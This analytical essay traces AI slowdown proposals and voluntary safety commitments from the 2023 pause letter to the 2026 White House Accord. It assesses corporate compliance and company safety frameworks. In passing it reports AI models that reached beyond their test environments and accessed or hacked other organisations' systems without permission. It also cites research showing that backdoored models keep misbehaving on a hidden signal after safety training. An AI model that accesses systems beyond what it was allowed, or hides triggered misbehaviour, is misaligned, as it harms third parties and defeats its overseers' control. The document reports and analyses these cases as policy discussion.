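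Amodei proposed three steps. First, each frontier company would give outside evaluators roughly the same access as its employees, so that they could check its safety practices and report incidents. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the pace of progress, with government help where competition law was an obstacle. Third, democratic governments would try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones. The steps did not have to happen in that order, and Anthropic immediately committed to the first. Amodei said that limiting the pace did not mean halting training.

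*AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported the responses over the rest of the day. Musk wrote "Dario is right" within about an hour. At 12:30, Altman agreed that the industry needed to pace frontier development, and he promised to let in outside evaluators too. At 7 p.m., Hassabis called the direction correct but said the details needed work. Berkowitz also wrote that Musk had "pointedly not joined previous industry-wide calls for any kind of slowdown". But Musk signed the 2023 letter, which contradicts this unless only calls organised by the industry count.

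### The reaction to Amodei

On that Saturday, David Sacks, a former Trump official, argued that a slowdown would let America's adversaries catch up. According to Berkowitz, he also dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. If they didn't, he wrote, everyone would know that the calls for a slowdown were a bid for "regulatory capture", meaning rules that suit the companies they are supposed to restrain, or "an election-season psyop".

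It was a good challenge, because a company that wants to slow down can do at least a little of it alone. But a company can also sincerely want a rule that binds everyone while refusing to follow it alone, just as a shopkeeper can support a Sunday closing law and still open on Sundays until it passes. Amodei had already accepted part of the argument about China, writing that democracies could slow down by no more than their companies' lead over Chinese ones.

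Others doubted Amodei's motives. The investor Chamath Palihapitiya thought he wanted to stop open models and concentrate power in Anthropic. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agreed that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous but objected to letting the industry police itself. He pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public.

In 2023 critics accused the people calling for a pause of being behind and wanting to catch up, and in 2026 they accused Amodei of being ahead and wanting to stay there. Either could be true, but critics can accuse anyone in the industry of seeking an advantage, whether ahead or behind. The accusation therefore doesn't help much in deciding whether a slowdown is a good idea, though it is a better reason to have someone else check whether the slowdown is real.

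President Trump signed a voluntary accord with AI companies at the end of September. On 30 November Amodei published a second essay, and this time he could point Sacks to an actual delay. Anthropic had postponed its next model's pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, from November to January. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces the passage in which he said the company would use the time mainly to improve the security of its model weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) and the model's alignment. He called six weeks "very substantial" because American labs are rarely more than a few months apart.

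ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reported that Anthropic would extend the delay if it wasn't satisfied by January. The evaluation group METR had recently estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier. If so, a six-week delay gives up about as much progress as a twelve-week delay would have a year earlier. Investors don't seem to have minded, since Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% that day.

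One commenter under StanislavKrym's post asked whether Anthropic had just finished a round of pretraining and would have spent those weeks on later stages of training anyway. Another replied that someone would surely blow the whistle on a fake pause. A third pointed out that Anthropic was also moving a significant number of researchers from capabilities to safety work, which is harder to explain as publicity. Outsiders can't easily tell whether the pause was real, which is a good argument for the evaluators Amodei had promised to let in.

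In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) still called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". He didn't want authoritarian states to build the technology first, he expected great benefits from it, and he thought it could be safe. He proposed a law with risk assessments, mandatory testing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on recursive self-improvement and a wider power to pace the frontier. The speed limit would be a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days, during which a company could not use a much more capable new model to help build later ones.

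The next day the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, replied that he hadn't gone far enough. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) wanted the United States to pause AI research and development as soon as possible, to gain time and show China it was serious, and then try very hard to negotiate an international slowdown. If China refused and seemed determined to race, Lifland thought American companies should resume, but as slowly as they could without losing.

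Amodei and Lifland disagree mainly about how long it will take to make AI safe. Amodei thinks an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. Lifland thinks making the risk very small would require many years of slowdown, far longer than America's lead, so a deal with China is probably necessary. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agreed with Amodei that federal rules should leave states free to go further and should not weaken companies' liability for harm. But he thought Anthropic's own safety standards were "woefully inadequate", and that its attempt to lead on safety from the front of the race was making everyone race faster.

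| | Pause letter, March 2023 | *Pacing the Frontier*, July 2026 | Amodei's first essay, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demand | Stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months | Build the tools to slow AI development deliberately | Slow the growth of capabilities, with outside evaluators and coordination between companies and countries |
| Trigger | GPT-4 and the race between labs | The prospect of automated AI research | Faster progress since the summer and the Hugging Face break-in |
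| Addressee | AI labs, then governments if the labs refused | The US government | Frontier companies and democratic governments |
| Signers | 31,810 on the Institute's page in August 2026 | 1,386 employees of frontier companies by September | Amodei alone, though Musk, Altman and Hassabis endorsed it that day |
| Response | No lab paused | A US–China hotline for AI incidents in September, but no agreed way to slow down | Anthropic began working with embedded evaluators and later delayed one pretraining run |

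### What would six months at the level of GPT-4 have bought?

Amodei thinks a slowdown in 2023 "made little sense", because nobody could have used the time well. The models of that period couldn't act coherently in the world or deceive anyone to a significant extent. Studying their alignment, he wrote, would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He was running a lab that didn't pause, so he isn't a neutral judge. But he is right that nobody could have learned in 2023 how hundreds of capable agents behave together, because no such agents existed.

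But he overstates the point. In October 2023 Anthropic researchers published a method for finding understandable features inside a tiny language model, far weaker than GPT-4. Three months later they showed that a model trained to misbehave on a hidden signal could keep doing so after safety training. Researchers could evidently learn something from such models. They also did this work without a pause, so a pause would have added only the extra research they could have done in that time.

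Another reply to Amodei doesn't depend on what researchers could have learned in 2023. If a six-month pause had delayed every later model by six months, the systems that worried him in the summer of 2026 would not have arrived until early 2027. By then researchers would have had six more months with the models in between, and governments six more months to prepare, so a pause in 2023 would still have provided extra time in 2026, when he says it is valuable.

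It is hard to say how much of the delay from a six-month pause would have lasted, because researchers could have spent the time finding better methods and designing the next run. Lifland estimates that Anthropic's six-week delay, which also lets research continue, pushes back dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days, or 5% to 7% of the delay. The same share of six months would be about 9 to 13 days.

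Lifland was modelling a single delayed run at a time when AI does much of the research, so his result is not a forecast for 2023. He also thinks the model underestimates the effect slightly. In 2023 companies depended more on larger training runs, and the letter called for all of them to stop. The lasting delay would probably have been between a couple of weeks and the full six months. By comparison, Lifland estimates that 60-to-90-day waiting periods starting in January 2027 would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months. Limiting what new models may do inside the company seems to cause a longer delay than briefly postponing their training.

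Governments would not have finished much during the pause. Had it started when the letter came out, it would have ended in late September 2023. Biden signed his executive order on 30 October, the British summit opened on 1 November, and EU negotiators agreed on the AI Act in December. A deadline might have hurried them, but even the Institute hadn't expected new rules within six months.

### Early, costly or useful?

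Some people now think the letter was right but early, which seems fair for the halt itself. The dangers that persuaded Amodei hadn't appeared yet, and a short pause would have given limited time. But the signatories had also asked for outside audits and for governments to track large pools of computing power, and it was not too early for this preparation. Three years later, more than a thousand lab employees were still writing that the world had no tools for slowing down. In his one-year review, Aguirre complained that even careful companies meant to keep experimenting until their systems were manifestly dangerous and only then consider a pause, which fairly describes what happened in 2026.

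There is less evidence that the letter damaged the movement's credibility. Executives do seem to avoid the word "pause", and Amodei's insistence that pacing isn't halting suggests that supporting a pause had become embarrassing. But if the letter had used up some of the public's patience, plenty remained in September 2026, when the leaders of four rival labs backed a slowdown within nine hours and members of Congress begged the Speaker to keep the House in session.

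The remaining possibility is that the letter enabled the later calls. Amodei cites it as an early version of the idea, but only to reject it, and both reasons he gives for changing his mind are events of 2026. The people who signed *Pacing the Frontier* could see from inside their own companies how fast AI research was speeding up, and they would probably have been frightened even without the letter. The Institute may have made it a little easier for them to say so, which is what Tegmark said he wanted. But the extinction statement of May 2023 probably did more, because it had shown employees that their bosses would sign such a statement too.

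## The choice of voluntary commitments in 2023 and 2024

Four months after the pause letter, the Biden administration obtained voluntary commitments from the leading American AI companies without asking any of them to slow down. Executives of Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI came to the White House on 21 July 2023 to announce them. Shivaram (2023), in *Biden and tech leaders announce commitments to manage artificial intelligence*, reported that the companies had worked on the text with officials for ten weeks.

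### The eight promises

OpenAI published the full list on its website. The companies promised to:

1. Red-team their models, which means having people try to make a model misbehave before anyone else does. Staff and outside experts would look for help with biological, chemical and radiological weapons, help with cyberattacks, dangerous use of tools, the ability of a model to copy itself, and bias.
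2. Share information with each other and with governments about dangerous capabilities and attempts to get around safeguards.
3. Protect unreleased model weights from hackers and from their own staff.
4. Reward outsiders for finding and reporting flaws.
5. Develop ways for people to tell whether a sound or image came from an AI.
6. Publish a report on each significant new model, covering its abilities, its limits and the results of safety tests.
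7. Give priority to research on risks to society, such as discrimination and loss of privacy.
8. Build AI that helps with problems such as climate change and cancer.

Where a promise mentioned particular models, it applied only to those more powerful than "the current industry frontier", which included GPT-4 and Claude 2. These promises therefore didn't cover the models people were already using. It was also unclear whether they would cover a new model that was better than GPT-4 but worse than a rival's latest, since "current" could mean July 2023 or the day of the release. The companies intended to keep the promises until regulations on much the same issues came into force.

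Some promises were much more exact than others. The fifth covers audio and visual content from a company's public systems, which should carry a watermark or attached data identifying the service or model, but not necessarily the user. Default assistant voices and other content that is easily recognised as artificial are exempt. An outsider could check this promise by generating a picture and looking for the mark. But the promise applies only to systems released after the company has developed its watermark, and it sets no deadline for developing one. *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context*, by Ee and O'Brien, also points out that the detailed version leaves out AI-written text, although the White House summary refers to AI-generated content in general.

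The fourth promise is much looser. A company can keep it by offering bounties, contests or prizes for reports of weaknesses, or by adding AI to its existing bounty programme. The wording doesn't specify which weaknesses must qualify or how much a company must pay. Zach Stein-Perlman, a researcher who tracks the labs' safety work, said in Transformer's *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House* that even a programme excluding many problems with models arguably complies.

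The largest gap was in the first promise. Ee and O'Brien pointed out that the companies did not say how red-teaming results would affect the decision to release a model. Under the promise as worded, a company could find that its model was dangerous, publish what it responsibly could about the danger, and release the model anyway.

### From seven companies to sixteen

On 12 September 2023, eight more companies signed: Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability. The White House (2023) called the commitments a "bridge to government action". Apple joined in July 2024, bringing the total to sixteen companies (White House, 2024).

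The second group of companies signed a slightly different text, the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023). It applied to any model more powerful than the company's own previous best. This was sensible, because a company like Salesforce might never have built a model beyond the industry frontier, and so might never have had to test one. But the new text also had more qualifications. Companies would test for each danger "where relevant", and both testing and sharing information had to be consistent with their contracts.

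### Why the White House chose promises

Officials presented the promises as a first step. Biden called them "real" and "concrete", but said in the same speech that managing the risks would take new laws and oversight (White House, 2023). His chief of staff, Jeff Zients, told Axios (2023) that legislation was needed to pay for experts, give regulators authority over the companies and make the new practices last.

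In 2023, Republicans controlled the House and Democrats the Senate. Chuck Schumer, the Senate majority leader, hoped to pass a broad AI framework within months, but he was still arranging briefings and planning round tables for the autumn. Axios (2023) wrote that getting a bipartisan bill to Biden's desk "remains an incredibly difficult task".

The administration also wanted to move quickly. Zients thought the government had acted too slowly on social media and must not repeat that mistake with AI. Officials admitted they could not tell whether a given AI product was safe, which Prabhakar, the White House science adviser, called "a bad place to be in". Ten weeks was very fast compared with the EU's AI Act, which took more than two and a half years to go from proposal to political agreement.

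A third reason was that voluntary commitments could serve as drafts for law. The companies' text describes the commitments as "designed to advance a generative AI legal and policy regime", and several people told Transformer that they let policymakers see prototypes of rules in action. A good rule about red-teaming is easier to write after several companies have tried red-teaming and published their methods. Ben Buchanan, Biden's special adviser on AI, told the Washington AI Network (2024) that private companies had invented modern AI, unlike nuclear or space technology, so the government first had to work out what its relationship with them should be.

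These are good reasons for starting with promises, but a draft is only useful if somebody turns it into a law.

### The executive order and the summits

Biden came closest to doing that on 30 October 2023, when he signed Executive Order 14110. The order, printed in the Federal Register (2023), relied on the Defense Production Act, which gives presidents some control over industry for national defence. It required the commerce secretary to make companies report their plans for training powerful models, their protections for model weights and the results of their red-team tests. Until the Commerce Department set its own criteria, the reporting requirement applied to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, or 10^23 if the training data consisted mainly of biological sequences.

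Owners of very large computing clusters also had to report them. The threshold was a theoretical capacity of 10^20 operations a second, at which a cluster would take about 12 days to perform 10^26 operations.

The July promises did serve as a draft for the order. It made it compulsory for companies to report tests of whether their models could help with biological weapons, find software vulnerabilities or replicate themselves, all of which were on the July list. Like the promises, the order did not limit what companies could build.

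It stayed compulsory for less than 15 months, until Donald Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, as the White House (2025) later confirmed to Congress. The revocation was foreseeable. Any president can cancel a predecessor's orders, and Tech Brew's *Apple is the latest tech giant to sign onto White House’s AI* (2024) had reported the previous summer that Republicans were vowing to repeal this one. Zients had wanted legislation partly to make the companies' practices permanent. The promises outlasted the order, at least on paper, because they were the companies' own.

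Three days after Biden signed the order, Britain's AI summit at Bletchley Park ended with a plan, also voluntary, to test frontier models before and after release. Governments would have a role in the tests, especially for threats to national security, according to the UK government's *World leaders, top AI companies set out plan for safety testing*. Ten countries and the EU took part, as did companies including France's Mistral and Musk's xAI, neither of which had signed at the White House. China had joined the summit's general declaration but is not listed as a participant in the UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023). By June 2024, Buchanan said, companies had promised the new US AI Safety Institute early access to their models, and the institute would begin testing that summer.

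At the next summit, in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to publish safety frameworks by the Paris summit of February 2025. A safety framework is a company's policy on which model capabilities it treats as dangerous and what it will do when a model reaches them. The group differed from the sixteen White House signatories, with Samsung and China's Zhipu AI among the new names. The companies also promised not to develop or deploy a model at all if they could not keep its risks below the limits they had set.

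The Seoul commitments filled much of the gap in the White House text, because a bad enough test result was now supposed to stop a release. But each company chose its own limits. Governments might eventually have set common ones, since 27 nations agreed at Seoul to work together on thresholds for severe risks (UK government, *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*). Some companies were also promising what they had already done. OpenAI's *An Update on our Voluntary Commitments and Safety Frameworks* (2025) dates its framework to December 2023, five months before Seoul.

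### What the critics said, and the replies

Critics had made the same complaint about the White House promises. The law firm Slaughter and May observed that the companies already red-teamed their models before release and published some information about them. Bloomberg Government's *Biden Vows to Stay ‘Vigilant’ on AI as Firms Unveil Safeguards* (2023) likewise said that the package formalised and expanded some existing measures, and that companies had to report risks such as bias but not eliminate them.

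The complaint is largely true, but it matters less than it seems. Brandie Nonnecke of the University of California, Berkeley, pointed out in *Three Reasons the White House AI Commitments Are a Game Changer* (2023) that technology companies had recently been laying off trust and safety staff and making it harder for outside researchers to use their systems. When companies are dropping good practices, a public promise to keep them is worth having. The promises also spread the practices of the more careful companies to others.

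A second criticism was that nobody could tell whether the companies were keeping their commitments. Axios' *White House gets AI firms to take safety pledge* (2023) found no metrics or benchmarks in the text, and officials could not say when the companies would report their progress or when outsiders would check it. Zients told NPR that the government would use "every lever" to enforce the commitments, but there was no clear plan for doing so.

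Nonnecke replied that the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair and deceptive business practices, could use the companies' reports and test records as evidence. She also doubted that a law forcing companies to disclose information would survive a free speech challenge, which companies can't bring over information they volunteer. Judges had struck down a Maryland law that made online platforms publish information about political advertisements, because it violated the platforms' right to free speech.

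This is a good argument for the promise to publish reports, since a regulator can show that a report is false. It is much weaker for a promise as vague as the one on bounties, because it's hard to prove that anyone has broken it. Nonnecke had been less enthusiastic a few days earlier, when she complained in Tech Brew's *The problem with Big Tech’s voluntary AI safety commitments* (2023) that the companies wanted to help develop "the test by which they will be graded". Still, it was an exaggeration to say that nothing could be verified. Some promises were specific enough for outsiders to check, so Transformer could report a year later that compliance was patchy.

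The most serious charge was that voluntary promises would reduce the pressure on lawmakers to legislate. Axios wrote that whenever Congress had tried to regulate online political advertising, privacy or content moderation, technology companies had made a new promise and the bill had failed. This had happened to Senator Amy Klobuchar's Honest Ads Act. The White House answered that it was still talking to Congress about legislation, and Klobuchar and several other senators said that week that the promises were not enough.

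Congress had passed no such law by July 2024, when Buchanan told Tech Brew that there were things the administration could not do without one. This is consistent with both the critics' prediction and the administration's original belief that Congress was unlikely to act. But if a law had only a small chance of passing anyway, the promises can't have reduced that chance by much. The critics' argument is most persuasive to someone who thought in July 2023 that Congress was close to acting, and few people did.

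Others objected to the companies' influence. Victor Menaldo, a political economist at the University of Washington, said in NPR's *The White House and big tech companies release commitments on managing AI* (2023) that established firms could "game" such rules while newcomers had no say. But most of the costly promises applied only to models more powerful than any yet released, which few startups could afford to train.

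Bender, one of the researchers who had objected to the pause letter, told Tech Brew that the government should regulate companies instead of compromising with them. She also thought that the promises to examine tool use and self-replication did not reflect "grounded thinking about actual risks", and suggested that Nvidia and IBM might have stayed away because they did not share the fantasy behind these promises. Both companies signed seven weeks later, and the version they signed still included the promise about self-replication. Since the Hugging Face break-in of 2026, the promise to examine tool use has looked like one of the better ones.

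### What else the White House could have done

The most ambitious alternative was licensing, which would have required a company to get a regulator's permission before training or releasing a powerful model. Altman had suggested this to a Senate subcommittee in May 2023, and Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, supported it on the day of the White House announcement. That September, Senators Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, proposed a framework that included it. Despite some support in both parties and in the industry, licensing looked unlikely within a year or two because it would have required a new regulator and a vote in a divided Congress. Three years later, when models were far more capable, an executive order from Trump still did not require licensing, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*.

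Members of Congress had also introduced narrower bills, such as the No Robot Bosses Act, on automated decisions at work, and a bill on AI and biosecurity. These had somewhat better prospects because they required less. Neither would have made developers test frontier models for all the dangers on the White House list.

Using existing agencies required no new law and was already happening. The FTC, which Bender and Nonnecke both considered an effective regulator, opened an investigation into OpenAI that same month. But its authority over unfair and deceptive practices did not give it a general power to demand safety tests before a release, and Buchanan said in 2024 that the government still had no authority to make companies disclose their training data to the public. The administration also didn't have to choose between FTC investigations and voluntary commitments.

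The White House could also have gone straight to an executive order, because the Defense Production Act was available in July as well as in October. But officials would have had to write the order without first working through the list of tests with the companies. They would have gained three months at most, and Trump could have revoked the order just as easily.

The best alternative was probably a stricter set of promises. Officials could have asked each company for a watermarking deadline, a named outside tester and a yearly public report on all eight commitments. None of this required Congress to act. Bender suspected that the text was vague because the companies would not agree to anything firmer, and she may have been right about outside testing. But it's hard to believe that all seven would have walked away over a deadline for their first progress report.

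## Whether companies kept their voluntary commitments

The White House never asked the companies to report on all eight promises, so outsiders had to work out who was keeping them. After a year, Transformer found that most companies technically met most of the promises, though often weakly. Microsoft and Meta did not seem to test whether their models could copy themselves, a danger named in the first promise. Meta replied that it did test how well its models could carry out cyberattacks on their own. According to the Washington Post, OpenAI rushed its tests of GPT-4o into a single week, and a whistleblower said staff had planned the launch party before they knew whether the model was safe.

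*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored all sixteen signatories on all eight commitments.

### The compliance study

The researchers split the promises into 30 yes-or-no indicators, two to seven per promise, and took the wording of each from the White House text. A company got a point if its own public documents showed that it had done what the indicator described. It got nothing if the documents gave too little detail or the researchers couldn't find any. They ignored leaks, press reports and anything released after 31 December 2024. Two researchers separately scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator and agreed on 363, or about 76%. The whole team discussed the rest.

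The average score was 52%. OpenAI came first with 83%, followed by Anthropic (80%), Google (77%) and Microsoft (73%). Apple came last with 13%, though it had signed only five months before the cut-off. The seven companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69%, and the eight that signed that September averaged 45%.

Companies did worst on protecting their model weights, where the average score was 17% and eleven of the sixteen scored zero. Only Anthropic described a programme for catching employees who might steal weights.

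OpenAI's score shows how the rubric works. It earned 25 of the 30 points:

| Promise | Points | What the researchers did not find |
|---|---|---|
| Red-teaming | 3 of 3 | |
| Sharing information | 4 of 4 | |
| Protecting model weights | 2 of 3 | A programme to detect insider threats |
| Rewarding reports of flaws | 2 of 2 | |
| Marking AI-made content | 4 of 4 | |
| Public reports | 5 of 7 | A full account of the model's limitations, and a list of appropriate uses |
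| Research on risks to society | 3 of 4 | A trust and safety team with real authority |
| Helping with society's problems | 2 of 3 | Work to help citizens understand AI |

OpenAI got full marks for red-teaming partly because its safety report on o1, its flagship model at the time, covered every kind of danger on the White House list. Anthropic was the only other company to earn that point.

Other points are more debatable. OpenAI got no credit for the $2 million fund it set up with Microsoft to teach voters and vulnerable communities about AI, which seems harsh. The reason given was that the fund was meant to explain what AI can do, while the promise also mentions AI's nature, limitations and impact. The two points for rewarding reports of flaws may be too generous. Wang and colleagues credited OpenAI with extending its bounties to problems with its models, citing an OpenAI page from 2023,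 but Transformer reported in July 2024 that the programme excluded such problems. Each point is worth about 3 percentage points, so changing a couple of them could put Anthropic ahead of OpenAI but would still leave Apple far below the average.

The totals also depend on how the researchers treated promises that didn't apply. Half of the companies had no models that generate images or sound, so they automatically got all four points for marking AI-made content. Without those points, the overall average would be about 49%. The 17% average for model weights counts Palantir as a zero, although Palantir isn't known to develop frontier models. The researchers gave Palantir full marks for this reason in the longer version of the paper, which raises the average to 23% and leaves ten companies with zero. Because every indicator counts equally, a company that did nothing to protect its model weights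 could still score 90% overall.

The study's main limitation is that it measures what companies disclosed, which may be less than what they did. Only the sixth promise required public reports. A company with excellent security scores zero if it publishes nothing about it, and it may have a good reason to keep quiet, since a detailed description of its defences would help thieves. Wang and colleagues accept this, but point out that at least one company disclosed each security practice they looked for, so the others could probably have disclosed more. The low score is therefore strong evidence that the public could not check whether companies kept the promise, but much weaker evidence that the weights were unprotected. Companies can also score too high, because they earn points for describing a practice whether or not their staff follow it.

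It's also hard to tell how much of what the companies did was because of their promises. All sixteen published what their models could do, but any company would want to tell its customers that. The researchers suspect that the first seven signatories scored higher because their business practices already matched the promises better. If so, the difference in scores mostly reflects how the companies differed before anyone signed.

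### The promises made at Bletchley and Seoul

The government testing agreed at Bletchley in November 2023 started slowly. Politico reported in April 2024 that most of the leading labs had not given Britain's AI Safety Institute early access. In August 2024 OpenAI and Anthropic signed agreements with the American institute, and by the end of the year the two institutes had tested an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before their release. Wang and colleagues found no company besides OpenAI and Anthropic among the sixteen White House signatories that had shown it was giving the government non-public information about its models.

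By 2026 the federal government had a new voluntary framework for reviewing frontier models, which supported an executive order of 2 June. The government kept the framework confidential, and that September a coalition of advocates asked Trump to publish it (ARI, *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework*, 2026). There are good reasons to keep some test results secret, such as those on biological weapons, but hiding the rules of the review is harder to justify because outsiders then can't tell whether a company has followed them.

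The Seoul promise to publish safety frameworks was easier to check because it had a deadline, the Paris summit of February 2025. A list of published frameworks that METR compiled shortly afterwards includes ten of the sixteen companies. Mistral, Samsung and Zhipu were among those not on it. xAI was on the list only because of a draft, which covered unspecified future models. It said it would finish the framework within three months, but missed that deadline too and published it in August.

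Ten out of sixteen isn't impressive, but the timing suggests that the promise made a difference. Meta, Microsoft and Amazon all published their frameworks in the eight days before the summit opened. They might have written something similar eventually, but it's unlikely that all three would have finished so close together without a deadline. None of the eight White House promises had a deadline, and the compliance study contains no evidence this clear that a promise changed what companies did.

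In 2025 several companies released major models without a safety report, or published one late. Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro available in March and published a short report about three weeks later, saying the first release had been experimental. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April without a safety report, saying it was not a frontier model. xAI released Grok 4 in July and published its report in August.

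Not all of these were broken promises. The White House text covered only models more powerful than the existing frontier, which arguably excluded GPT-4.1, and xAI never signed it. Google has the weakest excuse, because Gemini 2.5 Pro was one of the best models in the world when it came out and anyone could use it. Sixty British parliamentarians later accused the company of breaking its Seoul promise to be open about its testing. Researchers can still learn from a report that arrives three weeks late, but no one can use it to judge the release beforehand.

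### Companies rewrite their own frameworks

At Seoul the companies, including OpenAI and Google DeepMind, promised to follow frameworks that they wrote themselves and could revise at any time. In April 2025 OpenAI added a clause to its framework that lets it relax its safeguards if a rival releases a high-risk model without comparable ones. OpenAI would first have to confirm that the situation had changed, announce the decision, and judge that relaxing the safeguards would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. The same revision removed persuasion from the list of dangerous capabilities that OpenAI tracks. Five months later Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation, which is much the same danger, to its own list.

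In its original Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, Anthropic committed to pause training more powerful models if it could not put the necessary safeguards in place. In May 2025, days before first applying its stricter security standard to a model, the company narrowed that standard so that it no longer required protecting model weights from sophisticated insiders. Version 3.0 of the policy, published in February 2026, dropped the commitment to pause unilaterally. It separates what Anthropic will do by itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and many of the more demanding measures are now only recommendations. In return, Anthropic promised to publish a roadmap of safety goals and, every three to six months, a report on the risks of its models, with outside review in some cases.

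Anthropic argued that if careful developers stop while others continue, the least careful ones set the pace. The argument is reasonable, but it was just as true in 2023, when Anthropic made the commitment, and in 2024, when it made a similar one at Seoul. Its models had since moved closer to the point where keeping the commitment might require a sacrifice. A promise that a company withdraws at that point doesn't restrain it much. Yet nine months later Anthropic postponed a pretraining run over safety concerns when no promise required it to, so the wording of its framework was a poor guide to its behaviour, both when it promised restraint and when it didn't.

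### Did the promises displace law or prepare it?

Critics had expected the promises to reduce the pressure on Congress to legislate, but the Center for AI Safety said in *Leading AI Companies Join White House's Voluntary Commitment to Enhance AI Safety* that it hoped they would lead to binding rules.

By December 2026 several of the promises had counterparts in law. California's AI Transparency Act of 2024 is the closest match. It requires large providers to mark the images, video and audio their systems generate and to offer a free detection tool, both of which are in the fifth promise. SB 53 requires the largest developers to publish safety frameworks and reports on new frontier models, and the EU's rules cover testing, serious incidents and the security of the most capable models. None of these laws requires companies to offer bounties or to use AI against cancer and climate change.

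The resemblance between the voluntary commitments and later laws doesn't prove that the commitments led to the laws. The European Parliament voted for duties on the makers of foundation models in June 2023, a month before the White House announcement, so the idea for those duties can't have come from the American commitments. There is a much stronger case that voluntary commitments led to SB 53. By 2025 most of the leading developers were publishing safety frameworks, largely because of the commitments made in Seoul. Wiener could therefore write a bill that required what they were already doing, and companies find it hard to call a rule unworkable after following something like it for a year. When Anthropic endorsed the bill that September, it argued that the bill would turn existing practice into a legal duty for everyone.

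In Washington, the promises led only to Biden's short-lived executive order. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #16* noted at the time that officials were already preparing the order when they announced the promises. Congress has still passed no general law on testing frontier models, but the promises don't seem to be the main cause. Congress was divided until 2025, and after that the administration opposed most AI regulation. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) lists among Trump's achievements a December 2025 order aimed at the compliance costs of differing state laws. Given his objection to state rules on AI, he probably would not have written federal ones even without Biden's list of promises.

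### The 2026 Accord

Trump then adopted the same method. On 29 September 2026 he signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) explains that "super intelligence" is his preferred name for AI.

The Accord followed a series of alarming incidents. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had all disclosed that models had reached beyond their test environments, and Anthropic had reported four cases in which Claude models accessed other organisations' systems without permission. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes the four layers of control that the companies agreed to set up:

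1. Internal controls monitor what a model can do and how well aligned it is, during both training and deployment. They cover cyber, biological and chemical dangers, and companies should ensure that their models don't hack into other systems.
2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that someone fixes the problems they reveal.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls are working.
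4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from everyone involved and makes sure that the company fixes the problems.

The Accord adds no legal duties. It leaves open whether the measures will eventually become law, but the companies committed to them either way. Trump called the Accord "morally binding" and praised the companies' "tremendous self-policing" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). Amodei stressed that it was only "a start", while David Sacks treated the job as done. The vice president said the administration preferred working with AI companies to regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*).

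The criticism that voluntary commitments take the place of law is much more convincing for the 2026 accord than it was for the 2023 commitments. Biden's officials had also asked for legislation, while Trump presented self-policing as the answer, after incidents that had made some members of Congress desperate to act. There was more pressure for a law in 2026, so an accord could do more to relieve it.

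On 3 December officials met the six companies and set deadlines. SpaceX, which now owns xAI, took its place. The main deadlines appear in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters report carried by The Jerusalem Post. By 31 December 2026 each company is to form its internal safety team, hire an outside auditor and announce how it will introduce the controls. By 31 January 2027 it must have minimum internal standards for those controls, and it will "aim" to have its board committee meet to review compliance.

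### Do the new terms fix the old faults?

Wang and colleagues recommended that future commitments specify what counts as keeping them, suit the companies that make them, and allow the public to check whether they have been kept.

The deadlines are a clear improvement on 2023. In January anyone can ask each company who its auditor is, and a company without one will have missed a deadline it agreed to. But the companies write the "minimum internal standards" themselves. A similar arrangement at Seoul led most companies to publish something on time, but what they published varied in strictness.

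The Accord also suits its signatories better. In 2023 the White House had companies such as Palantir promise to guard the weights of frontier models, though they weren't known to be building any. All six companies in the Accord develop their own models, although Nvidia mainly sells chips. However, this narrower group leaves out eleven of the sixteen earlier signatories, including Microsoft and Amazon.

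The new promises cover training as well as deployment, which matters because several of the 2026 incidents happened during tests, before any release. They also partly address the old complaint that a company could find a danger, report it and release the model anyway, because the board committee is now supposed to make sure that the company fixes the problem. But the companies did not promise to hold a model back until the problem is fixed, so on this point the new promises are weaker than what most of them had promised at Seoul.

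The board committee might also help when executives ignore safety warnings, because it would hear directly from the internal team and the auditor. Basu notes a New York Times report that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking other systems. Another internal team wouldn't solve that problem if executives could ignore it too. But the hacks happened even though OpenAI had set up a Safety and Security Committee in 2024.

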